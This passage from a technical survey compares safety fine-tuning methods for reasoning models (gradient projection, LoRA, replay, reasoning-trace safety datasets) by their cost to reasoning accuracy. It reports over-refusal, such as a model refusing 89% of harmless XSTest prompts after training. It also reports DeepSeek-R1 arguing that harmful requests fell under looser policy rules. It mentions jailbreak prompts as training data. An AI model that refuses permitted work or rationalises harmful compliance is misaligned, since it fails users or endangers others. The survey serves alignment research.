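An exact projection would leave the model's final probabilities unchanged for text in the sample. If the first layer's outputs don't change, the second layer receives the same inputs as before, so its outputs don't change either, and the same holds for every later layer. This requires projecting every matrix that safety training updates and freezing everything else, including the normalisation weights between layers.

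With a threshold above zero, each layer's outputs shift a little, so later layers receive changed inputs, as they do with a mask. The equation for one layer doesn't limit the combined shift at the last layer.

Reasoning traces make this worse because each token the model samples becomes an input for everything that follows. Suppose safety training gives each token a 0.1% chance of differing from the one the original model would have written with the same random draws. A 500-token answer would stay identical about 61% of the time, but a 10,000-token trace would stay identical less than once in 20,000 times. Most changed tokens are probably harmless. But after the first one, the model is continuing text the original model would not have written, and NSPO protects it only to the extent that its inputs lie in directions present in the sample.

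A thousand ordinary examples may rarely show a model abandoning a failed approach or returning to a case it set aside thousands of tokens earlier. Niu and colleagues didn't test whether this matters, since they trained two chat models with a maximum length of 512 tokens. The natural fix is to build K from the reasoning model's own long traces, but that would probably protect more directions and leave fewer for the safety update.

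### OGPSA: removing reference gradients

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect the loss on a few reference tasks instead of the outputs of each layer. Their method is OGPSA (orthogonal gradient projection for safety alignment). They use 200 examples of helpful answers and 200 of truthful ones, and each set produces one gradient over all the model's weights. They turn the two gradients into perpendicular unit vectors, u₁ and u₂, and subtract from each safety gradient g its components along them:

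g̃ = g − (g·u₁)u₁ − (g·u₂)u₂

Projecting the gradients of the two reference losses out of the safety gradient removes only two directions, even in a model with seven billion weights. A step against the remaining gradient reduces the safety loss faster than any other step of the same size that, to a first approximation, leaves both reference losses unchanged.

Here is the calculation for two weights and one reference task. Let the reference gradient be (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). Let the safety gradient be (2, −4). Its component along u is 2 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.8 = −2, so the projected gradient is

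(2, −4) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.2, −2.4)

With a learning rate of 0.1, the original step is (−0.2, 0.4). It would lower the safety loss by about 2.0 and raise the reference loss by about 3 × (−0.2) + 4 × 0.4 = 1.0. The projected step is (−0.32, 0.24). It would lower the safety loss by about 1.6, which is 80% of the original reduction, and the estimated change in the reference loss is −0.96 + 0.96 = 0.

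The estimate of zero ignores curvature. If the reference loss has a curvature of 10 along the projected step, the step raises it by ½ × 10 × 0.16 = 0.8, almost as much as the original step was predicted to. Taking ten steps, each a tenth as long, reduces this increase if the reference gradient is recalculated before each one. Each short step then raises the loss by about 0.008, for a total of about 0.08. If the steps all follow the same line, they don't help, because the model ends up in the same place as it would after the single long step.

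This is why Sun, Zhang and colleagues refresh the reference gradients every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 in DPO. They tested the schedule on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which answered 3.3% of the factual questions in SimpleQA correctly before safety training. Ordinary DPO lowered this to 1.6%. With OGPSA, the score was 3.4% with refreshing and 1.5% without it. On the knowledge test MMLU, however, the score was two points higher without refreshing.

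First-order protection also does little when a reference loss is already at its minimum, because the gradient is close to zero and its direction mostly reflects which examples were in the batch. This would happen at the start of training if the model itself had generated the reference text, for the same reason that the linear term disappears from the KL expansion behind Fisher scores. All the damage would then come from the quadratic term, which OGPSA ignores.

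AdamW can also partly undo the projection, because it divides each coordinate of the gradient by a running estimate of that coordinate's size. Early in training, it could turn (3.2, −2.4) into something close to (1, −1). That direction is no longer perpendicular to (3, 4), and a step of (−0.1, 0.1) raises the reference loss by 0.1. NSPO has the same weakness. Projecting AdamW's step instead of the gradient would solve the problem.

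The choice of reference tasks strongly affects what OGPSA preserves. SimpleQA accuracy after DPO was 1.9% when OGPSA used only the helpfulness gradient and 3.2% when it used only the truthfulness gradient. The number of examples mattered much less, and 50 per task did about as well as 200 on this test.

For mathematics, Sun, Zhang and colleagues replaced both reference sets with 200 GSM8K problems during SFT. The model scored 11.0% on AIME 2024 and 7.7% on AIME 2025, compared with 8.8% and 6.1% after ordinary SFT. Each gain is less than one problem out of 30, and they report neither error bars nor the model's AIME scores before safety training. The result is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how the method would affect a reasoning model with much more accuracy to lose.

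OGPSA also uses more computing resources than NSPO. SFT took 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 1 hour 49 minutes without it. Each direction OGPSA stores is as large as the model, so two directions take 28 GB for a model with seven billion weights at two bytes each.

### Projecting only when gradients conflict

OGPSA removes the shared component even when safety training would help the reference task. Suppose the safety gradient in the example were (2, 1) instead. A step against this gradient would lower both losses, but OGPSA would still project it to (0.8, −0.6). This would cut the estimated safety progress from 0.5 to 0.1 and lose the improvement on the reference task.

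SAVeR², by the separate team of Sun, Liu and colleagues, avoids this waste. At each GRPO step it computes a safety gradient gₛ and a reasoning gradient gᵣ, and changes the safety gradient only when their inner product is negative:

g̃ₛ = gₛ − (min(0, gₛ·gᵣ) / ‖gᵣ‖²) gᵣ

It then adds β₁gᵣ, so the model also trains on reasoning problems directly. Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that the safety tax after T steps is at most

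(L/2) Σ η² ‖g̃ₛ + β₁gᵣ‖²

The sum runs over all the steps, η is the learning rate, and L limits how quickly the reasoning gradient can change as the weights move. If the gradients stay about the same size, halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps halves the bound. L is unknown for a large model, so the formula can't predict how many points of accuracy the model might lose. The proof assumes that gᵣ is the true reasoning gradient, but training estimates it from a batch of problems.

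SAVeR² makes that estimate worse by selecting the reasoning problems whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient. It does this to preserve more of the safety gradient, but the selection leaves out the problems that safety training is most likely to harm.

Unlike the other two projection methods, SAVeR² has results on reasoning models. On the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation, accuracy on MATH-500 was 92.8% before safety training, 93.1% after training with projection and 90.6% after training without it. On the coding test LiveCodeBench, the corresponding scores were 39.8%, 33.7% and 32.5%. If the test had 166 problems, which would fit all three scores, the model trained with projection solved two more problems than the model trained without it, but ten fewer than the original model.

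Projection also raised the score for safe reasoning traces from 68.7% to 78.0%. It is not obvious why constraining the safety gradient would do that, so some of these differences may be variation between runs. There is some evidence that projection helps a reasoning model, but it is fairly limited, and the LiveCodeBench result contradicts the claim that projection eliminates the safety tax.

### LoRA: limiting the rank

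LoRA can be used without finding the weights or directions that reasoning uses. At rank 1, the matrix B is a single column and A a single row, so the weight update BA responds to one direction in the layer's input and adds one direction to its output. Both are learned from the safety data alone, so they may be directions that matter for reasoning. The hope is that a single direction is enough to teach refusal without doing much harm to reasoning.

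Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested this on the Qwen-7B, Llama-8B and Qwen-14B distillations of DeepSeek-R1. They trained each on DirectRefusal, with full fine-tuning for 5 epochs and LoRA for 10, and evaluated the model after every epoch. They measured reasoning on AIME, GPQA and two coding tests, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per answer and averaging accuracy over eight answers per question.

LoRA made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, with little loss of accuracy. The 14B model scored slightly lower on coding and the 8B model slightly lower on AIME, while the 7B model improved across the tests.

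The comparison is somewhat unfair to full fine-tuning. Both methods used a learning rate of 5e-5, which is high for updating every weight, and LoRA had ten checkpoints that could show a good result, while full fine-tuning had five. Xue and Mirzasoleiman mention that the fully fine-tuned models often refused to answer coding questions. LoRA may therefore have preserved some of the accuracy by keeping the models willing to answer, rather than by preserving their ability to reason.

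LoRA did less well in some of the experiments described earlier. Lee et al. and Li et al. saw reasoning accuracy fall, and Xie et al. saw no gain in safety with QLoRA. LoRA is worth trying first, but a low rank doesn't guarantee that safety will improve or that reasoning will be preserved.

### How small the update can be

Xue and Mirzasoleiman then used the 14B model to look for the smallest update that still works. They compared settings by their Pareto frontiers, the checkpoints that no other checkpoint from the same setting beats on both safety and reasoning.

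Rank 1 gave the best frontier on AIME and nearly the best on GPQA. Rank may not be the only reason. LoRA multiplies BA by α/r, where r is the rank, and the paper lists α as 16 throughout. If that also applied here, the multiplier was 16 at rank 1 and 4 at rank 4, so the runs also differed in effective step size.

Adding LoRA to the attention layers made little difference, so the study focused on the MLP layers. Each MLP layer has three matrices: an up-projection that expands the input, a gate that controls how much of the result passes through, and a down-projection that shrinks it again. Training only the up-projection did about as well as training all three, and better on the coding tests. Training only the gate or only the down-projection did worse.

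Finally, they applied rank-1 LoRA to the up-projections of 16 of the model's 48 layers. Training layers 17 to 32 matched training all 48 on AIME and GPQA and was slightly worse on coding, while training layers 5 to 20 or 25 to 40 was noticeably worse. The best of these updates trains about 300,000 parameters, or 0.002% of the model. The better results from the middle layers fit earlier work that found the clearest signals of harmfulness there.

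Xue and Mirzasoleiman also combined LoRA with protected directions. After training at rank 4, they removed from the update any overlap with the 64 strongest input and output directions of each original weight matrix. Safety fell, so they scaled up the remaining update by up to 25% to restore it. The best result beat ordinary LoRA on AIME and GPQA, but the trade-off was slightly worse on one of the two coding tests. The strongest directions of a weight matrix are used for everything the model does, so they may be a poor guide to which directions matter for reasoning.

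### The cost of surplus rank

To explain these results, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse a linear model that first learns a base task, which stands in for reasoning, and then trains on a second task, which stands in for safety. The two tasks use perpendicular sets of input directions. In the safety data, the base task's directions contain only weak noise.

Full fine-tuning learns the safety task perfectly and forgets the base task completely. The old weights respond to the noise and cause small errors on the safety data, so training eventually removes those weights.

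LoRA can't remove them all, because its rank is limited. Let r_s be the rank that the safety task needs. If r is smaller than this, the model can't fully learn the safety task. If r is larger, training uses the surplus to erase the strongest directions of the base task, one for each extra rank. The resulting base-task loss is at most

C × (r − r_s) / D

plus a small term. C is the loss from forgetting the task completely, and D is the stable rank of the base task's weights, which measures how many directions the skill is spread over. With a surplus of 8 and D = 118.5, the loss is at most 7% of C. With D = 15.5, the limit rises to 52%. In a simulation with D = 1.2, no choice of rank worked for both tasks.

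If reasoning is spread over many directions and refusal over few, the theory predicts that LoRA should work well and that its exact rank shouldn't matter much. But nobody has measured D for reasoning in a real model.

The theory also relies heavily on the assumption that training runs until it converges. Suppose the safety signal has a variance of 1, the noise has a variance of 0.001, and the learning rate is 0.4. Under the paper's update rule, each step multiplies the remaining safety error by 0.2 and the base task's weights by 0.9992. After ten steps, the safety error is almost zero, while the old weights have shrunk by less than 1%. In this model, stopping early would prevent the forgetting even without LoRA. The theory therefore explains why surplus rank can be harmful better than it explains why a few epochs of full fine-tuning damage real models so badly.

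Xue and Mirzasoleiman expected ordinary instruction following to be easier to damage than reasoning because it would involve fewer directions. To test this, they trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a chat model, to refuse harmful requests. As predicted, LoRA did not give a good trade-off between safety and performance on three language-understanding tests. But this model was also much smaller than the reasoning models, and the tests were different, so the number of directions is only one possible explanation.

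Sun, Zhang and colleagues saw a similar failure on a larger chat model. After SFT and then DPO, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on the instruction-following test IFEval fell from 64.3% to 29.4% with LoRA and to 51.9% with full fine-tuning. The learning rate was 1e-4 for LoRA and apparently 1e-6 for full fine-tuning, which could account for much of the gap.

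## Replaying reasoning data during safety training

Replay trains directly on the reasoning examples and needs no importance scores or projections. OGPSA instead projects reference gradients out of the safety update. Sun, Zhang and colleagues included data mixing among the baselines for OGPSA.

### The mixed loss

Replay minimises a weighted sum:

total loss = safety loss + λ × reasoning loss

Each loss is the average negative log-probability per token, and λ sets how much the reasoning data counts. Most developers set λ indirectly by shuffling the two kinds of example together. If reasoning makes up a share r of the mixture, λ is r/(1 − r), the formula that Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) use in *GR-SAP*. A 10% share gives a λ of 1/9, and a 50% share gives 1.

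In the OGPSA example, the safety gradient was (2, −4) and the reference gradient was (3, 4). If the reference task is reasoning and λ is 0.4, the combined gradient is (3.2, −2.4), the same as the one OGPSA's projection produced. OGPSA in effect sets λ at every step to cancel the first-order damage to reasoning, while a fixed λ can be too small or too large. With a learning rate of 0.1, a step at λ = 0.1 still raises the reasoning loss by about 0.75. A step at λ = 1 lowers the reasoning loss by 1.5 but makes only half as much progress on safety as the original step.

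Unlike OGPSA, replay can also repair damage to reasoning. If safety training raises the reasoning loss, the reasoning gradient usually grows and pushes the loss back down. SAVeR² gets the same benefit from the reasoning gradient it adds at each step.

Replaying earlier training data to preserve a model's abilities predates reasoning models. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022 with reinforcement learning from human preferences, the model's scores fell on several standard language tests. OpenAI greatly reduced the drop by adding a training term that raised the log-probability of pretraining text. Replay during safety training uses reasoning traces in place of pretraining text.

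### Share of examples and share of tokens

Suppose a dataset has 900 refusals of 100 tokens each and 100 reasoning traces of 8,000 tokens each. Reasoning makes up 10% of the examples but 800,000 of the 890,000 tokens, or about 90%.

Whether λ depends on the share of examples or the share of tokens is determined by how the training code averages the loss. λ is 1/9 if the code averages within each example and then across examples, but almost 9 if it averages over all the tokens together. Because the same dataset can give weights that differ by a factor of 80, "10% replay" alone isn't enough information to reproduce a paper's training.

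Truncating every example at 2,048 tokens reduces replay data to about 69% of the tokens. More importantly, the model then never trains on the end of a longer trace, which contains the final checks and the answer.

Replay can also make up a smaller share of the tokens than of the examples. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes a 120-billion-parameter model that Locai Labs made by training Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super on Welsh, British culture and command-line tasks. Replay made up 22% of the examples but only about 10% of the tokens in the dataset, because the command-line sessions averaged almost 20,000 tokens. The set reserved for long reasoning traces made up less than 0.5% of the tokens. The model still scored 94.0% on GSM8K, compared with 93.6% before the training. But Drayson trained with LoRA at a low learning rate, so replay may be only part of the reason.

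### How much replay is enough

*SAFEPATH* (Jeung, Yoon et al., 2025) varied the ratio of harmful prompts to mathematics solutions when training a reasoning model, the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. The mix contained 80 examples, and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the mathematics solutions. The method teaches the model to begin its trace with "Let's think about safety first" when a prompt is harmful, and applies no loss to the rest of the response.

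With 10% safety data (8 examples), the model got most of the safety gain on BeaverTails and lost about one point on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Raising the safety share to 100% changed little on either test.

This is weak evidence about replay, because a model can answer ARC-C questions without long reasoning. Accuracy also stayed about the same when the mixture contained no mathematics, so the test could hardly have shown a benefit from including it. The 10% figure is hard to apply to other safety data, because only eight tokens of each safety example counted towards the loss. If the mathematics solutions averaged 4,000 tokens, the safety examples supplied 64 of roughly 288,000 such tokens.

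Replay shows no clear benefit on the harder tests either. Jeung and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter distillation on 400 harmful prompts without replay, and it kept its AIME24 score of 46.7% and almost all of its MATH500 score (94.4%, down from 94.8%). The 8-billion-parameter model trained on equal numbers of safety and mathematics examples but fell from 53.3% to 50.0% on AIME24 and from 90.4% to 84.0% on MATH500. Because the models differ, this doesn't show that replay did harm. Training on eight tokens per example probably does so little damage that replay has little to prevent.

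Replay did not prevent a large drop in reasoning performance under negative preference optimisation (NPO), a harsher method that lowers the probability of harmful responses relative to a reference model. Jeung and colleagues added a loss on the same mathematics data with λ = 1, but the 8-billion-parameter model still fell from 53.3% to 33.3% on AIME24, a loss of six questions out of 30. The drop might have been larger without replay, but there is no matching run for comparison.

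Two studies tested the ratio more thoroughly on other task pairs. *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training* (Reynolds, 2025) trained Flan-T5-Base, a 250-million-parameter model, to solve linear equations. The second task was language inference, judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

| Language-inference share of examples | Equations solved (%) | Language-inference accuracy (%) |
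|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.1 | 81.0 |
| 0% | 12.0 | 16.5 |
| 6.2% | 11.7 | 83.8 |
| 12.5% | 11.7 | 84.5 |
| 25% | 11.7 | 85.6 |
| 50% | 12.0 | 86.2 |

A 6.2% share was enough to preserve the second skill, with almost no loss in the first. There are good reasons to doubt that such a small share would preserve long reasoning. Random guessing among three labels would score about 33%, so a model that scores 16.5% has probably stopped giving valid labels, and a few examples could be enough to restore the format. The 6.2% share also amounted to about 26,000 language-inference examples, because each pass included almost 393,000 equations. At the same share, a safety run with 1,000 refusals would include only about 66 reasoning traces. Reynolds also ran each setting only once.

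GR-SAP does the reverse, replaying safety data while a chat model learns another task. Fang and colleagues have the model write risky requests and answer them, then revise the answers that a separate moderation model flags as unsafe. After Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on GSM8K with a 10% share of this data, 0.9% of its answers to WildJailbreak prompts were harmful, compared with more than 20% without replay. At a 30% share, the rate rose to 8.1%. Training on the MATH dataset gave the same pattern, with 0.6% at a 10% share and 4.5% at 30%.

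Fang and colleagues suggest that too much added data brings in noise. Their theoretical bound on lost safety doesn't predict this, since one of its terms shrinks as λ grows and the others don't depend on λ. A better explanation may be a shortage of revised answers. They try to make these half of the replayed data, but typically less than 10% of the model's answers are unsafe. A larger share of replayed data could use up the revised answers and leave easy cases to fill the rest.

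Averaged over five tasks, Llama-3 gave harmful answers to 6.3% of prompts with no replay, 5.9% with its unedited data and 0.6% with the revised data. Most of the gain therefore came from the new safety training in the revised answers rather than from replaying what the model already did. The best share for this data is weak evidence of the best share for mathematics traces.

The study does support a more general warning that adding replay data can backfire. *DataRx* (2026) reports a similar pattern with public safety datasets. Adding a few examples from Aegis sharply reduced the success of attacks on models trained on GSM8K, but adding more sometimes reversed part of the gain. Safety got worse as the share of examples from BeaverTails, a noisier dataset, rose.

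### Original data or fresh traces

Developers can replay either the data the model first learned to reason from or new traces sampled from the model just before safety training. A distilled model's original traces came from a larger model, and later training may have moved the distilled model further from them.

Fresh traces have a useful mathematical property. Let π₀ be the model before safety training, π the model during it, and x a text sampled from π₀. Then

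KL(π₀ ‖ π) = average of log π₀(x) − average of log π(x)

The first average doesn't depend on the weights being trained, so minimising the ordinary loss on fresh samples is the same, on average, as minimising drift from the starting model (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026, *Forgetting in Language Models*). The average gradient of this loss is zero at the start of training and becomes nonzero only when the model drifts.

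Replayed traces that the model didn't write itself start changing its behavior from the first training step. Suppose the model begins a certain line of a proof with "So" 70% of the time and "Thus" 30% of the time, while the replayed traces use "Thus" 90% of the time. Replay will then push the model towards "Thus", even if safety training never changed how often the model uses either word.

Replay works only if the traces come from the starting model. If developers resample them from a model that has already drifted, the average gradient at that point is zero, and replay no longer pulls the model back. Keeping only the correct solutions would restore some of the pull. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) suggests refreshing self-generated data at the start of each epoch, but that advice is about the data that teaches the new task.

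Replaying the model's own text has worked better in most experiments. Marek and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Ordinary replay of another model's pretraining data made it forget more general knowledge than training with no replay did. Replaying its own samples didn't cause this extra forgetting. A KL loss worked well on both kinds of text, because it compares the model's predictions with its earlier ones instead of teaching it to reproduce the text.

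Bansal and Sanghavi (2025), in *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting*, compared replaying original pretraining data with replaying the model's own samples on Olmo-1B, a small model whose pretraining data is public. Training on mathematics lowered its average score on general tests from 29.5% to 23.6% without replay, 24.7% with pretraining data and 28.2% with its own samples. Replaying the samples barely reduced GSM8K accuracy, while replaying pretraining data cut it from 29.5% to 15.1%. Bansal and Sanghavi suspect that raw pretraining text is too noisy. Curated reasoning traces are much cleaner, so the gap between original data and the model's own samples may be smaller for them.

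They also trained the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation on 32,000 medical questions with reasoning. One kind of replay data was the model's own answers to the medical questions. The other was text it wrote from an empty prompt, which often included the self-corrections typical of its reasoning. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Training | Medical tests | AIME24 | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | GPQA |
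|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 45.0 | 84.0 | 46.6 | 49.0 |
| Medical data only | 48.1 | 35.8 | 81.8 | 47.1 | 43.4 |
| With its own medical answers | 46.9 | 40.0 | 82.4 | 44.7 | 43.4 |
| With its own free text | 52.5 | 51.7 | 84.6 | 49.8 | 44.4 |

Free text gave the best result in every column except GPQA, where all the trained models stayed well below the starting score. The rise above 45.0% on AIME24 is a difference of two questions and could easily be noise, but the recovery from 35.8% is more convincing. This is some of the most relevant evidence for replay because it comes from a reasoning model and includes hard tests. However, the new task was medicine, and medical reasoning is much closer to mathematics than a refusal is.

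The method behind the weaker result with medical answers gives the model two different targets for the same question. In safety training, those targets would be the model's old harmful answer and the refusal that should replace it. Replay prompts should therefore come from ordinary reasoning problems, and developers should filter free text from an unsafe model before using it.

Reinforcement learning replays only the problems, so it needs no stored traces. The model writes a new trace each time, and the reward checks the answer. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used 3,000 mathematics problems, 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 harmless prompts that models tend to refuse. Its method, RECAP, starts some traces on the safety prompts with flawed reasoning that the model must overcome. Two DeepSeek distillations trained with RECAP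 kept their AIME2024 performance, and on MATH and GSM8K they beat models trained on the same prompts with SFT or standard reinforcement learning. All three methods used the mathematics problems, so the comparison doesn't show how much those problems contributed.

### What replay costs and where it fails

Replay takes extra compute mostly because the traces are long. In the example with 900 refusals, adding 100 traces multiplies the training tokens by almost ten. Fresh traces also take time to generate, and if only half of the solutions are correct, getting 100 correct ones requires about 200 samples. Replay may make up some of this time by shortening training, because Marek and colleagues found that it let small models train at a high learning rate, and so in fewer steps, without much forgetting.

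Tuning the ratio means repeating the training and evaluation for each value. To make this practical, Drayson tested mixtures on a 4-billion-parameter model before training the 120-billion-parameter one. This works only if the best mixture is similar at both sizes. The original data is also often unavailable. Of the four models that Fang and colleagues tested, only OLMo 2 came with its training data.

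Replay also protects only the skills that the replayed examples use. A set of short algebra problems may keep algebra accuracy high while the model gets worse at code, or at problems where it must abandon a failed approach. Even the free text in the medical experiment, which was not limited to one subject, recovered little of the loss on GPQA. The amount and quality of the data matter too, since R1-7B lost much of its MATH-500 accuracy in Li and colleagues' SafeChain run despite the added reasoning examples.

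Mathematics traces are also unlikely to prevent over-refusal, because they don't include harmless requests that sound dangerous. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* separately tested adding such requests to the training data of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation. Without them, the model refused up to 54.7% of the harmless prompts on XSTest. Adding 100 of them to 1,000 safety examples reduced refusals to 12% or less, with only a small loss of safety.

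A small model may not have enough capacity to learn something new and keep what it already knows. Marek and colleagues trained a model with 6 million parameters on 17,000 tokens per parameter, and it couldn't learn Spanish without losing English, even with a KL penalty on English text. Developers now train some small models at even higher ratios, up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. Learning to refuse probably takes far less capacity than learning a language, so this limit may rarely matter for safety training.

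Some safety data harms reasoning so little that replay is hardly worth adding. The training mixture in the same study contained 1,000 safety examples, 100 harmless requests and no mathematics. When the safety examples included reasoning traces, the 7-billion-parameter model's average over MATH-500, AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench stayed between 57.4% and 59.7%, compared with 58.4% before training. An 8-billion-parameter distillation lost between one and five points, depending on how the researchers wrote the traces.

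## Safety data that contains reasoning traces

DirectRefusal has only a stock sentence in place of a reasoning trace. Other safety datasets include traces with reasoning about what the user wants, whom it could harm and how to respond.

Safety examples that contain reasoning traces may damage reasoning less than examples without them, because they don't teach the model to think only briefly about harmful requests. A model that learns to do this could also think only briefly about mathematics problems.

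The traces may also be closer to the model's normal style. When SFT trains on a token that the model gives probability p, the gradient pushes up that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, so the push is about ten times larger for a token with probability 0.01 than for one with probability 0.9. Training on text that the model would probably have written anyway therefore changes it little. But a long trace in an unfamiliar style could do more damage than a short refusal, because it contains more surprising tokens.

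### How developers built the datasets

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAFECHAIN*, started with 50,000 prompts, split evenly between harmful and harmless ones and between plain and adversarial wording. They used a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek distillation to generate five responses to each. They kept a prompt only if the moderation model Llama Guard classified all five responses as safe, then picked one of the five at random. This left 40,000 examples, about 55% of them with harmless prompts.

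The five-out-of-five rule favours prompts that the distillation already handled well. If its responses to a prompt are safe 95% of the time, the prompt has a 77% chance of being kept, but at 50% the chance is only 3%. This may be why SafeChain improves safety so little. In the original tests, it raised R1-7B's share of safe answers on StrongREJECT, a set of about 300 harmful requests, from 36% to 53%. When Lee and colleagues applied the same rule to Qwen3-8B's own responses, training on the data that passed didn't make the model safer.

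In *RealSafe-R1*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) instead prompted DeepSeek-R1 to look for risks while reasoning and to refuse if they were obvious. They had tried giving it written safety policies, but it sometimes generated arguments that a harmful request belonged in a category with looser rules. After removing responses without a clear refusal, they had 10,000 examples with direct harmful requests and 5,000 with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They argued that this data would preserve reasoning because it stayed close to the distilled models' normal output.

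The reasoning results largely support this. Safety training changed the five distilled models' average scores across MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench by between −1.9 and +1.2 points. LiveCodeBench scores fell for all five, by up to 3.6 points. Over-refusal was a much bigger problem, since the dataset had no harmless prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 8% of the harmless prompts on XSTest before training and 89% afterwards. For the 32-billion-parameter model, refusals rose from 5% to 19%.

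*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is much smaller, with 1,000 examples. The team gathered about 530,000 harmful prompts from 18 sources and cut them to 41,000 by removing near-duplicates. They wrote a policy for each of eight kinds of harm and gave DeepSeek-R1 the relevant policy with each prompt, so that its traces would apply the rules explicitly. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each response for safety, use of the right policy and sound reasoning. The team chose the final 1,000 from the 2,368 examples that got full marks on all three, keeping a balance of topics and sources.

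Full fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered the average reasoning score of five distilled models by 1.1 points. The changes ranged from a loss of 3.0 points on R1-7B to a gain of 1.3 on the 32-billion-parameter model. R1-7B's share of safe responses rose from 45% to 93%. Training on lower-scoring examples instead raised that share to only 84% and gave about the same reasoning score, so the strict filter seems to have improved safety without affecting reasoning.

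R1-ACT has even shorter traces. In, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *R1-ACT*, used 900 harmful prompts and 100 harmless ones. Each trace on a harmful prompt has three parts:

1. The opening sentence of a DeepSeek distillation's trace, which usually restates the request.
2. A sentence by GPT-4o explaining why the request is harmful.
3. A stock sentence that ends the reasoning.

The examples leave out the final answer when the prompt is harmful. When it is harmless, they begin with a sentence from GPT-4o explaining why the request is fine, followed by the reasoning and answer from the distillation. The examples average 171 tokens, compared with 359 for STAR-1 and 1,052 for SafeChain.

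After QLoRA training, R1-7B complied with 17% of harmful requests, down from 79%. Its average score on three mathematics tests and one coding test fell from 72.6% to 69.5%, while three other distilled models improved slightly. Training R1-7B on refusals without the three-part structure lowered the average to 55.8%.

*Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same team, keeps almost the same recipe but explains it differently. Reasoning models can recognise harmful requests nearly perfectly when asked, but the team argues that they have learned to go straight from understanding a problem to solving it. The team also tested traces that skip the opening restatement of the problem and found a clear loss of reasoning ability. About 99% of DeepSeek-R1's traces begin by working out what the problem is, so the team attributes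 the loss to a mismatch with the model's usual pattern. Adding a single opening sentence restored most of the lost ability.

### Does SafeChain preserve reasoning?

Jiang and colleagues concluded that SafeChain preserves performance on all six of their mathematics and coding tests. Several other groups have since measured how training on the full 40,000 examples affects the same two distillations. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after training.

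| Measured by | Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Answers per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | R1-7B | 40.0 → 33.3 | 83.4 → 83.6 | One |
| In and colleagues | R1-7B | 43.3 → 16.7 | 84.6 → 80.6 | One |
| Wang and colleagues | R1-7B | 46.7 → 50.0 | 86.2 → 86.6 | One |
| Lee and colleagues | R1-7B | 49.6 → 49.2 | 90.2 → 91.5 | Eight |
| Jiang and colleagues | R1-8B | 16.7 → 43.3 | 86.6 → 83.2 | One |
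| In and colleagues | R1-8B | 23.3 → 16.7 | 72.4 → 71.6 | One |
| Zhang and colleagues | R1-8B | 50.6 → 40.5 | 91.3 → 90.1 | Several |
| Lee and colleagues | R1-8B | 47.5 → 41.7 | 87.4 → 86.5 | Eight |

The AIME results with one answer per question are too noisy to support strong conclusions. For example, in one R1-ACT experiment, adding a short instruction to judge whether a request was harmful raised the AIME score of the SafeChain version of R1-7B from 16.7% to 46.7% without further training. The same instruction lowered the original R1-7B's score from 43.3% to 26.7%.

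The more reliable results, which are averaged over several answers, show little change for R1-7B and a loss of six to ten points on AIME for R1-8B. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, average reasoning scores also fell by five points for the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and by four for the one with 1.7 billion. So SafeChain roughly preserves accuracy on MATH-500, but the broader claim is too strong. SafeChain also made some Qwen3 models less safe, raising the 8-billion-parameter model's rate of harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 4% to 39%.

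The evidence for the claim is stronger when SafeChain is compared with data that has no traces. Jiang and colleagues also trained R1-7B on short safe answers that GPT-3.5 wrote to the same prompts, and its LiveCodeBench score fell from 39.3% to 14.5%. After training on SafeChain, the score was 39.6%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the traces, because the two datasets were also written by different models.

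### DGR: rewriting the data in the model's own words

Xie and colleagues published their rewriting method, distribution-grounded refinement (DGR), in February 2026. Before training, the model restates each trace and each answer separately, keeping the original decision. A filter checks for rewrites that run on without finishing and rewrites that discuss the rewriting task, using words such as "rephrase". DGR replaces failed rewrites with the original text, so the finished dataset can still contain some original text. Training is ordinary SFT with the same settings as before.

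The table shows the results for s1.1-7B with full fine-tuning, in percent. The last column is the average share of safe responses on three tests.

| Training data | Version | GPQA | MATH500 | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | Average | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 39.9 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 38.3 |
| DirectRefusal | Original | 25.8 | 10.2 | 26.6 | 11.5 | 18.5 | 99.5 |
| | Rewritten | 37.9 | 65.6 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 48.7 | 96.3 |
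| R1-ACT | Original | 24.7 | 20.0 | 35.2 | 4.3 | 21.1 | 98.4 |
| | Rewritten | 31.3 | 59.0 | 60.0 | 18.9 | 42.3 | 98.4 |
| STAR-1 | Original | 31.3 | 54.3 | 66.3 | 11.0 | 40.7 | 98.4 |
| | Rewritten | 34.8 | 64.4 | 69.7 | 7.6 | 44.1 | 98.1 |

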